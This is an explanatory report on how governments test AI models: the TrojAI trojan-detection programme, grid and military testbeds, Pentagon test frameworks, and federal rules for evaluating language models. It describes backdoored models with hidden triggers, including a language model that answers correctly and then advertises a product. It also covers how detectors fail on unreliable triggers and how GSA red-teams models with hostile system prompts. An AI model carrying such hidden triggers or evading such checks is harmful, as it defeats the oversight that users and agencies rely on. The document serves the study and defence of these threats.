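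The triggers became more varied as the programme went on. Early ones were coloured shapes on road signs. Others were a tint over a whole photograph and a cross of lava squares that made a game-playing model walk into the lava. Some triggers were too easy to find. One sabotaged language model had the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" and, given the first word, always supplied the other two. The test team later made subtler models that answered a question correctly and then advertised a fictional product.

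#### Scoring the detectors

NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector by −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the right answer. The penalty is 0.69 for a fifty-fifty answer and 6.9 for giving the wrong answer a probability of 99.9%. A detector that was right and fully confident about nine models, but made that mistake on a tenth, would average about 0.69, the same as one that answered fifty-fifty every time. Teams responded by capping their detectors' confidence, and spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities when they might have been working on finding triggers.

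NIST later made the area under the ROC curve (AUC) its main measure. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen sabotaged model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC suits a research competition, but it doesn't give a buyer a threshold for rejecting a model. It also doesn't reflect how common sabotaged models are, which affects the share of alarms that are false. At the football stadium, most alarms were false because few spectators were on the watchlist. About half the models in TrojAI had triggers, so a detector that caught 90% of sabotaged models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones would be right in nine alarms out of ten. If only one model in 1,000 on the market has a trigger, the same detector would be right in fewer than one alarm in 100. Nobody knows the true share, but it is surely well below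 half.

#### How well the detectors worked

Weight analysis, one of the two approaches that did best, looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is quick, and one team's version had an AUC of 0.99 on models that classify PDF files as safe or malicious. The same team scored only 0.75 on models that find objects in photographs and 0.72 on another set of malware detectors. Triggers are harder to detect in larger models because many small changes can have the same effect as a few big ones.

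Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

A model can behave as though it has a trigger when nobody put one there, which caused difficulty for both approaches. If most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, a model may learn to identify cows wherever there is grass. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans, and an attacker can potentially exploit them too. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but a buyer might wrongly conclude that the supplier planted it.

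False alarms would probably be more common outside the competition. The test team tried to use only accurate models, so that detectors would not flag poor training as sabotage. It set aside about 28,000 others that missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus. An agency choosing among real products cannot exclude the badly trained ones in advance.

#### How well they carried over

The test team checked whether detectors worked on models other than those they were built for. It ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, which all used fairly similar image-classification models, on the models from the other two rounds. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on the others. Another team gradually improved, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on second-round models and passably on third-round ones. Moving from image models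 to text models took the teams substantial new work, and many detectors built for one kind of model could not run on the other at all.

Detectors often did better on the published models than on the withheld ones, as expected. But in the image round that the team examined most closely, they did not do significantly better on the scoring set than on the third set. Repeated submissions had apparently not leaked enough information about the scoring set to matter, at least in that round.

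More worryingly, a later experiment showed that detection can get much worse when triggers are less reliable. For a round on language models, NIST had accepted a sabotaged model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1 on the 12 test models. The test team then tried their detectors on sabotaged models that had failed the 95% rule, and results varied widely, in the worst case falling to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker has no reason to follow NIST's rule. A trigger that works only occasionally may be enough if he can try it many times or if thousands of people use the model. The weakness is not universal, since the same experiment on an earlier round of question-answering models produced a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. But the perfect scores mean little because they came from only 12 models, all with unusually reliable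 triggers.

Detectors were also extremely sensitive to details of how the model was trained, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. A buyer rarely knows these details. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that each team's detectors miss different trojans.

#### Removing a trigger

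In the last part of the programme, researchers tried to repair models, because discarding an expensive model over one trigger is wasteful. NIST scored the repairs by fidelity, which is the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that remains. If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and ordinary accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

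Image models could be repaired fairly well. Deleting suspicious connections cut the trigger's success rate to 24%, but it also reduced the accuracy of models that had never been sabotaged to 51%. A more elaborate method cut the success rate to 7%, kept accuracy at 96% or above and had a fidelity of 0.97. However, its developers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them sabotaged, along with examples of the triggers in action, and few buyers will have comparable training material.

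Language models were much harder to repair. In one snapshot of the leaderboard, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers in the repaired models still worked about two-thirds of the time. One team got the triggers' success rate down to about 40%, but the repair also reduced its models to guessing level, 25%, on a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

TrojAI was a research programme, so its scores were not used to decide purchases. Drawing on the programme, Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before critical use, and they warn against relying on any single safeguard. They think traditional detection methods are obsolete because triggers in large language models can now be abstract ideas rather than fixed phrases.

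### Mjölnir: attack testing for the power grid

In April 2026, the Energy Department launched Mjölnir, a testbed specifically for AI models that help to plan, operate and manage the electricity supply. The department's cybersecurity office built it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users upload their own models and choose from a variety of attacks, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

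The results are meant to show how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how well it works after something has failed or an attacker has got in. The last measure is unusual, and it is useful because a grid operator has to keep supplying power during an attack. The operator needs to know whether a model that has lost one of its data feeds becomes slightly less accurate or recommends something dangerous.

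Mjölnir is open to utilities, grid operators, equipment and AI suppliers, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". A utility can use it to run the same attacks on several models and measure which is most robust and by how much. It helps that the users share an industry, because two utilities that forecast demand have much more in common than a court and an air force. When the department announced the testbed, it named no models and gave no scores. It also set no pass mark, just as NIST sets none for its face tests.

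Users also need a copy of a model to upload it, and those who rent a language model usually don't have one. In July 2026 the Department of Energy added a second testbed, Stormbreaker, for language models and agents. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that it did so because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings as well as on the model. A conventional benchmark changes only the model.

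Stormbreaker offers two kinds of experiment. In one, the tester changes a single component, such as a tool or a line of the instructions, and measures the effect. In the other, the tester makes a task progressively harder until the model fails. A utility could use the second kind to learn, for example, how many simultaneous faults an agent can handle before it starts making things worse. That is more informative than a pass at one level of difficulty. The department did not publish results for Stormbreaker at its launch either.

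### From the laboratory to the field

The Pentagon has its own software for testing robustness. Its research agency, DARPA, has worked on attacks against AI for years. An earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences for machine learning. In 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to test whole military systems under realistic conditions.

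The case for SABER is that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that these results may not show how well the attacks would work in a real operation. They could exaggerate the danger, because a sticker that fools a camera in good light may do nothing in rain or dust. But an enemy can also attack parts of the system that the laboratory left out, in which case the results would understate the danger. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that there are "more areas of vulnerability than just the model", and mentioned the sensors, the data links and the physical surroundings.

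Bastian set out the plan in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of preparation, a red team spends nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles in a series of exercises, which should establish baseline measurements for attackers and defenders. The team then repeats the process with drones, and the programme ends with a write-up of the tactics that worked. Proposals for the 24-month programme were due in May 2025, so the work should run into 2027. DARPA currently describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

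### When a model survives every known attack

A testbed can run only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Vassilev and colleagues accept that this is a serious limitation, because the value of a defence also depends on how well it withstands unforeseen attacks. In their experience, new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fail against an attack their inventors had not considered. They therefore want researchers who propose a defence to try hard to break it themselves. This work is slow, and researchers have an incentive to stop early.

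Cryptographers can prove that some codes are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the machine learning methods in wide use. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. Other researchers have described hidden triggers that no detector could find, although it is unclear whether anyone could plant them in practice.

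Testing against known attacks can still be useful despite these results, because a prompt that exists in theory may take an attacker years to find. This is the main reply from defenders of such testing. Vassilev and colleagues argue that it can block many routes and make a successful attack take more effort than most attackers can or will spend. If a published attack does work on a model, the agency may also learn of the weakness before an amateur attacker does.

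The reply is persuasive for a probate chatbot, where the likely attacker is a prankster who will spend only a few hours on it. It is much weaker for a power grid or an armed drone, because a hostile government has the resources to invent new attacks and can keep them secret until it needs them. Vassilev and colleagues themselves conclude that organisations that use models for high-stakes work may need measures beyond adversarial testing.

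One such measure is to design the system assuming that an attack will eventually succeed. Vassilev and colleagues suggest splitting work among several language models with different permissions, or letting a model handle untrusted material only through a tightly defined interface. An assistant that cannot send email or open web links has far fewer ways to pass a user's messages to a stranger, even if an attacker hides instructions in the inbox. An agency can also check those permissions with ordinary software tests, because it can fully specify a rule such as "the assistant may not send email".

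## The Pentagon's test frameworks and shared software tools

DARPA designed SABER to attack whole military systems because much can go wrong outside the model. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), now the Super Intelligence Office, had already applied similar reasoning to testing in general. The frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced in May 2024 divide testing into four levels: the model, its integration into a system, its use by people, and its performance on realistic missions.

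### What each level adds

Suppose an army wants a drone that looks for enemy trucks and alerts an operator when it finds one. At the model level, testers run the image model on stored pictures and count the trucks it finds and the bushes it mistakes for trucks. They can run thousands of trials cheaply because no drone has to fly.

In systems integration testing, testers put the model into the drone. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides for testers, lists reliability, compatibility and security among the things to evaluate at this level. The drone's software might shrink each picture to save bandwidth, so that a truck 60 pixels long in the test pictures is 15 pixels long in flight. No test of the model alone would reveal this problem.

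At the next level, testers assess whether the system helps its users understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. An operator who has dismissed 30 false alerts in an hour may also dismiss a real one, and an operator who has seen 50 correct alerts in a row may stop checking them.

Operational testing uses representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries. An enemy will hide its trucks under netting, put out decoys and jam the radio link, and the operator may have been awake for 20 hours.

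Performance can drop sharply from one level of testing to the next. Suppose the model finds 95% of trucks in stored pictures, the radio link delivers 90% of the alerts in time, and operators respond correctly to 80% of those. If the three rates are independent, the system deals with about 68% of trucks, and this figure doesn't account for the enemy hiding any. The system can also do better than the model, since an attentive operator may spot trucks that the model missed.

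Testing at the different levels can overlap. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, recommends examining users' trust, teamwork between people and machines, and unexpected behaviour early enough to avoid costly rework. The department's companion *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that run with little or no human control, and calls for repeated evaluation as the systems' abilities grow. When there is no operator to catch the model's mistakes, tests at the other three levels have to supply more of the evidence.

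### Turning performance into a test strategy

Even at the model level, correctness is only part of what matters. CDAO wants testers to evaluate models and their data on several dimensions of performance, chosen to suit the system and the mission. Its software covers robustness, resistance to attack, bias and the explanation of results, among other things. A test planner might turn such dimensions into a strategy for the drone like this:

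| Dimension | What the mission might require | What testers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Find most trucks without swamping the operator | Trucks found, and false alerts per hour |
| Robustness | Work in haze, rain and vibration | Loss of accuracy as each condition worsens |
| Security | Work when an enemy paints patterns on a truck | Trucks found under the strongest attack the team can devise |
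| Evenness | Find old and new trucks, on sand and on snow | Accuracy for each type and background |
| Speed | Keep up with the camera | Images per second on the drone's own processor |

The frameworks are guides to what a strategy should consider, so the planner still has to set a threshold for each row and find enough suitable pictures to test it.

Choosing a metric is harder than it looks. If the drone analyses 16 images a second and films a truck for ten seconds, the model gets 160 chances to find it. A model that recognises trucks in only 30% of images might therefore do well enough, although a model that misses a truck in one image tends to miss it in the next. But a false alarm rate of 1% per image, which sounds low, would produce almost ten false alerts a minute. CDAO's testers learned from supporting real programmes that the metrics they start with "will not be the correct metrics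 for the system".

CDAO advises teams to save some pictures for later, because their first attempt at dividing them between training and testing will almost certainly be poor. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a checklist for programmes, also includes the question of whether there are clear indicators for retiring a system, which test plans can easily omit. A drone unit, for example, would want to agree in advance how many trucks its model could miss before the unit retires it.

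### Shared tools and common interfaces

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is CDAO's software for testing at the model level. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* says that Pentagon programmes previously tended to build their own tools, with little guarantee that these were mature or compatible with others. Kitware, a contractor on the project, has an interest in describing the problem as serious, but a CDAO survey also found that programmes were paying for their own test resources and still wanted shared ones. Many testers knew little about AI, and there were few tools for simulating realistic conditions.

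CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) set out the original aim of creating compatible test programs for many kinds of models and computing environments. Compatibility mattered because each pairing of separately written tools can need its own translation code, so connecting ten models to ten datasets could take 100 translations. If every model and dataset follows one common format, 20 are enough.

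MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a standard from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, provides that format. It defines five kinds of component. A dataset holds the images and correct answers, and a data loader passes them on in batches. An augmentation alters the images, a model makes predictions, and a metric compares those predictions with the correct answers. A tester can replace one component without changing the other four, much as in Dioptra.

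Software can check automatically that a component has the right functions and data types, but it can't check that the data mean what the next component assumes. For example, some programs store an image's colours in the order red, green, blue, and others in the reverse order. Either order would pass the check, but a mismatch would swap red and blue in the images the model receives. MAITE also has no standard yet for recording how a tester set up a whole experiment, although making tests repeatable is one of its goals.

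### One model, from dataset to report

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis work through the example of a tester who must decide whether an object detection model is ready for use on a drone. The model does well on ordinary aerial pictures, but the tester worries about fog and about rain on the lens. The engineers use a single photograph to keep the demonstration short, and say a real evaluation would need a set of images that represents the intended use much better.

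With a full set of pictures, the tester would start by checking the data. Drone video contains many nearly identical frames, and splitting them between the training and test sets contaminates the test. The cleaning tool in OpenTeams' *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial* looks for such frames. It shrinks each image, removes the colour, breaks the image into coarse and fine patterns, and records which patterns are stronger than average. It treats images as near duplicates if their records almost match. The method can miss rotated, cropped or flipped copies, which is a weakness when a drone circles the same car park.

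The tool also flags outliers, such as very dark pictures or implausibly large boxes around objects. OpenTeams, a software company, includes removing outliers as part of data cleaning but notes that some are rare cases worth investigating. A tester who deletes them all may delete the only foggy pictures in the set, which would raise the model's score by making the test easier.

Next comes a check for distribution shift between the training pictures and those from the field. In the method described in OpenTeams' *dataeval Shift Tutorial*, an existing image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and statistical tests compare the two collections. One of them, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

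D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of training pictures whose value is x or lower, and F₂(x) is the same share for field pictures. If 70% of training pictures but only 30% of field pictures fall below some value, D is at least 0.4.

The network learned from ordinary colour photographs, so its numbers may be less informative for satellite images or unusual sensors. DataEval's *Getting Started* says the underlying software accepts infrared and many other kinds of image, so a tester with a thermal camera could run the check, find no shift and be wrongly reassured. A detected shift is a reason to test the model on the new images, because the shift alone doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen.

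RichardWebster and Veenhuis then run the model on their untouched photograph. It detects five people, 15 cars, a motorcycle and two trucks. This takes about 62 milliseconds on a laptop processor, or 16 images a second. The drone's computer could well be slower.

They next apply artificial haze in 30 steps, from none to very thick, and compare the detections at each step with the original ones. A detection counts as the same if the area shared by the old and new boxes is at least half the total area they cover. For example, two boxes ten pixels square, one shifted sideways by three pixels, share 70 of 130 pixels, or 54%, so they match. The final score, mean average precision, combines missed and false detections for each class of object and then averages the classes. Before they begin, the engineers confirm that an unchanged picture scores 1.

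The score falls almost linearly as the haze thickens, reaching zero at a setting of about 2.5. The model stops detecting small objects first. In the test report, the engineers write that the model copes with light haze, misses small and background objects by a setting of about 1, and would need further training or another remedy above 1.5. Someone would have to convert the 1.5 setting into metres of visibility before a commander could use it as a rule for flying.

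To test the effect of rain, they add as many as 275 droplets to the lens. The score falls again, but less smoothly, because a droplet in front of a car lowers it more than one in front of empty road. They recommend repeating the test with different random placements, and suggest a water-repellent coating or a routine for cleaning the lens, neither of which changes the model.

The demonstration treats the model's own detections on the clear photograph as the correct answers, so a score of 1 means only that the detections have not changed. If the model misses ten cars in clear weather, missing them again in fog does not lower its score. The classes also count equally, so losing the only motorcycle lowers the score by a quarter of the maximum, as much as losing all 15 cars. The engineers partly attribute the loss of distant objects to fog that thickens towards the horizon, but the code they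 print gives the software no depth information, without which it treats the scene as flat, so the objects' small size may be the whole explanation.

None of this undermines the method, which the engineers offer as a complement to field data. Simulating fog is a cheap way to find out where a model is fragile. A tester could then collect a few hundred real, correctly labeled pictures in those conditions to check whether the simulation was right.

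The tester can also use JATIC to attack the model, with a library from IBM or a testbed from Two Six Technologies, and then investigate the failures. Kitware's explanation tool produces heat maps showing which parts of a picture most affected a detection. If the map for a car highlights the road markings around it, the model may miss cars parked on grass, a flaw much like the one in TrojAI's cow example. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* recommends reviewing a few important pictures instead of generating maps in bulk, because a person has to interpret each one.

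Finally, the software turns the results into slides. It can also store them as records that testers can search and compare across models and datasets, according to OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*. This saves a lot of clerical work, but people still decide whether to fly in fog.

### What JATIC leaves out

CDAO limited JATIC to model testing, the first of its four levels, reasoning that model tests apply to many missions while later stages require more knowledge of each mission. It began with two tasks, classifying images and detecting objects in them. The original call for prototypes also excluded language, although Bennet (2022), in *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, confusingly described the programme as addressing "out-of-scope" issues such as natural language processing.

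That seems to have changed little. The PyPI listing for *checkmaite*, a program that joins the JATIC tools together, describes its focus as having "since expanded" but names only the original two tasks. MAITE could in principle cover text, because it defines its components separately for each kind of task. The metric would be the difficult component. Testers can measure whether two boxes overlap, but a summary of an intelligence report has no single correct version to compare it with, which is the problem Alaska's courts had with probate.

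CDAO has tested language models by other means. In a red-teaming pilot whose results it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on military medical tasks and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. These findings are useful, but the method requires many experts, and someone has to organise them again for the next model. CDAO's testers say generative AI has made it even more important to evaluate the person and the model together, which JATIC was not designed to do.

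### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

While CDAO was building these tools, the Pentagon cut the staff of the office that oversees the fourth level. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. In his memo, he described some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

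The armed services carry out most operational tests themselves, so testing did not stop. But the office still had much to work out about AI. Slides from 2023, published by the defence industry association NDIA, list the office's priorities, which included defining an adequate test of an AI system and working out how to test one that changes over time. A smaller staff will presumably take longer to do this.

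Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), issued in January, then shortened the time available for testing. It set a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and made the ability to do so a primary criterion for buying them. Most of these are language models, which JATIC does not cover.

Congress has asked for a more formal process on a slower timetable. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models by June 2026. The team has until June 2027 to produce a department-wide framework for assessing models, including standards for performance, testing and security, and until January 2028 to assess major systems. The 30-day goal was set roughly 17 months before the framework is due.

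Hegseth argued for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks. If the current model misses 10% of threats and a new one misses 5%, every 10,000 threats that pass during testing mean 500 avoidable misses. Old models also have known weaknesses that enemies have had time to study. Soldiers who use a model will also find problems that no test team thought of.

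The argument for fuller testing is that nobody can know whether the new model's miss rate is really 5% without testing it in the setting where soldiers will use it. Suppose there is a probability q that the model has a hidden flaw that makes it miss 70% of threats in the field. Its expected miss rate is then 0.05(1 − q) + 0.7q, which exceeds the old model's 10% once q is above about 8%. Thirty days is also very short for the upper levels of testing. One full exercise a day would give 30 trials, and by the rule of three, even a perfect record would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

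Speed is easiest to justify when users would notice a flaw quickly and could return to the old model, so 30 days may be enough for an assistant that drafts routine memos. For a model that helps choose targets, the first sign of a flaw could be a strike on the wrong building, so a fixed deadline makes little sense. Automated tools can speed up testing in both cases, but operators still need time to learn when to distrust a new model.

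### The supplier as a security risk

All four levels of testing examine a system as it is when tested. They can't show what the supplier might do to the model afterwards, which became the central issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a supplier from its contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

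The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The general concern is reasonable, because a supplier that controls a model can retrain it, change its filters or withdraw it, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Testers might also miss behaviour that a supplier had planted in advance, since some TrojAI detectors did poorly on language models with unreliable triggers.

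But Anthropic had asked openly for limits on two uses, which is very different from secretly sabotaging a product. Other suppliers of closed models have much the same technical power over them, so that power alone does not explain why the Pentagon should single out the company that objected to its terms. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

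The two rulings concern separate designations, so the California decision did not cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon can reduce the risk that any supplier poses. It can run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and check that the file's cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file, matches that of the copy it tested. It can also contractually require suppliers to give notice of updates, and keep a second supplier's model ready. Classified tests, in which the National Security Agency has a role, may reveal some dangers that public tests miss. But a fixed copy is soon no longer the latest model, and under the 30-day goal the Pentagon would have to keep accepting new models from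 the same suppliers, with about a month to check each.

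## The US civilian platform USAi and the dispute over Grok

US civilian agencies use many of the same language models as the Pentagon, but under different rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells them when they must test a model before using it. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, negotiates prices and runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try models from several companies. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has been difficult for both agencies to handle.

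### What the budget office requires

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets the main rules on testing. They apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The law firm Covington (2025) lists privacy, health, critical infrastructure and access to government services among the interests covered. The definition would probably include a model that recommends which disability claims to refuse, but normally not a chatbot that helps staff draft memos. National security systems have separate rules.

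Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the AI in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. OMB anticipated that many agencies would not have a copy of the model, which Mjölnir requires. These agencies must use another method, such as sending questions to the service and studying the replies, or giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Questioning the service directly gives better evidence, because a supplier that runs the test knows it is a test and may see the correct answers.

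The agency must also assess the likely effects on the public, have that assessment reviewed by someone who did not develop the system, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal decisions. None of these requirements includes a minimum accuracy, so each agency sets its own.

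Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if they conclude in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. For all other systems, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to either document that they were following the rules or stop using the systems.

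### How far agencies have complied

Agencies had made uneven progress when the deadline passed, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which the trade news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact AI uses, including help with reviewing colonoscopies, and retired or pulled back four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. GSA published an inventory that did not sort its uses by risk.

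The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had published no update. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph someone and search a database for their face. The lack of public evidence about testing matters here because false alarm rates in such searches vary widely.

The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Those changes may well be right, since office assistants are rarely used to make decisions about people's rights. But each agency judges whether its own systems need testing, and it has an incentive to say they don't because it would have to do the testing.

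Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy used one to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which should have made the waiver unnecessary.

In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency was running a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans but had left it out of its AI inventory. Its managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

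The inspector general disagreed and seems to have the better argument. OMB says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, and a fraud flag may largely determine whose loan an investigator examines. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

In the same month, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the Internal Revenue Service had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Unclear guidance is part of the problem. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that OMB had not clearly explained how to evaluate and audit AI that handles sensitive data.

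The high-impact category may also be getting narrower in practice. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. Yet Amazon's biased hiring tool also helped evaluate job applicants.

### Neutrality as a contract term

OMB's rules on political neutrality apply much more widely. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every new contract for a language model to address two principles, whatever the agency plans to do with the model. The first is truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty, and the second is ideological neutrality, which rules out slanting answers in favour of a dogma. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

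Agencies mostly check compliance by reviewing documents from the supplier. They must ask for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests, but OMB does not require agencies to run their own.

One example of a bias test from OMB uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for 200 speeches praising one party's policies and 200 matching speeches for the other party. Suppose the model refuses only the first party's speech in 25 pairs and only the second party's in ten. If the model had no leaning, a split at least that uneven among those 35 pairs would happen about 2% of the time, so the tester would have fairly good evidence of a slant.

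However, equal treatment can conflict with truth-seeking. If one prompt asks for evidence that a vaccine is safe and its partner asks for evidence that the vaccine is a plot, a model that argues both equally strongly would do well on the pair test but mislead users who send the second prompt. Someone has to decide which pairs should get matching answers, and people with different politics will choose differently.

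GSA has since given the government an explicit right to run such tests. Its AI contract clause, mandatory for new contracts from 19 October 2026, allows the government to evaluate language models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) includes reactions from people who had commented on earlier drafts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was relieved that GSA had cut most references to the neutrality principles, which she considers technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what "ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose output they dislike.

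McSherry's objection is practical as well as political, because two testers who define "ideological" differently could give the same model opposite marks. But the right to evaluate is still useful, because agencies can use the same clause to measure accuracy or security.

### What USAi measures

When GSA launched USAi in August 2025, it described the platform as an evaluation suite where agencies could explore the strengths and limits of different models before buying. Staff could use it to chat, write code and summarise documents. By September it had models from OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*. USAi resembles Huang's proposed federal testbed, but with the roles of GSA and NIST reversed, since GSA runs the platform and later brought in NIST to help with the methods.

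USAi lets agencies compare models side by side while staff do their normal work. It records how people use each model and scores the models. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told FedScoop that users learn which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. A ranking helps agencies choose between products, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough.

Usage data need similar caution. Staff may use a model heavily because it is fast and agreeable, and never notice that it misquotes regulations. If an agency's staff compared two models' answers to the same requests and preferred one model 55% of the time, the agency would need about 400 comparisons to reduce the margin of error to five percentage points. It would still know only which answers its staff liked. A benefits office would learn more if specialists graded each model's answers to 400 of its own past cases.

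Each agency gets its own copy of USAi, and GSA cannot see the usage data in other agencies' copies. This protects sensitive work, but if a model at one agency starts citing regulations that don't exist, GSA will not automatically find out and warn the others.

USAi was free at first, but GSA began charging a platform fee plus usage costs in September 2026 and is now moving from small pilots to wider operational use, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). This makes GSA's tests before release more important, because a wrong answer can now affect more people than in an experiment, where it usually affects only the person running it.

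### How GSA approves a model

Before making a model available on USAi, GSA evaluates its safety (for example, whether it produces hate speech), measures how well it answers questions, and red-teams it. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the approval process in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA approves "families" of models based on their results, and a safety board considers whether each family meets its standards.

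Approving whole families saves a lot of work because suppliers often release new versions. But versions of one product can behave quite differently, so a family's approval is weak evidence of how its newest version will behave unless GSA repeats the tests.

Whitman planned to test Grok with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Testers would run the model with no system prompt, then an ordinary one, then what he called a "negative" one, presumably written to provoke bad behaviour.

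Suppose a model produced hateful text in four trials out of 1,000 with no system prompt, in none with a careful prompt, and in 300 with a hostile one. An agency could reasonably use that model if it alone controlled the prompt, but the same results would be alarming if the supplier could rewrite the prompt at any time.

FedScoop found a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF in GSA's public code, along with a guide to testing language models for harms such as toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it used other red-teaming tools. In March 2026 it also did not respond to questions about its marking scheme and whether it would publish its assessments, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many hateful replies in 1,000 a model may give and still pass.

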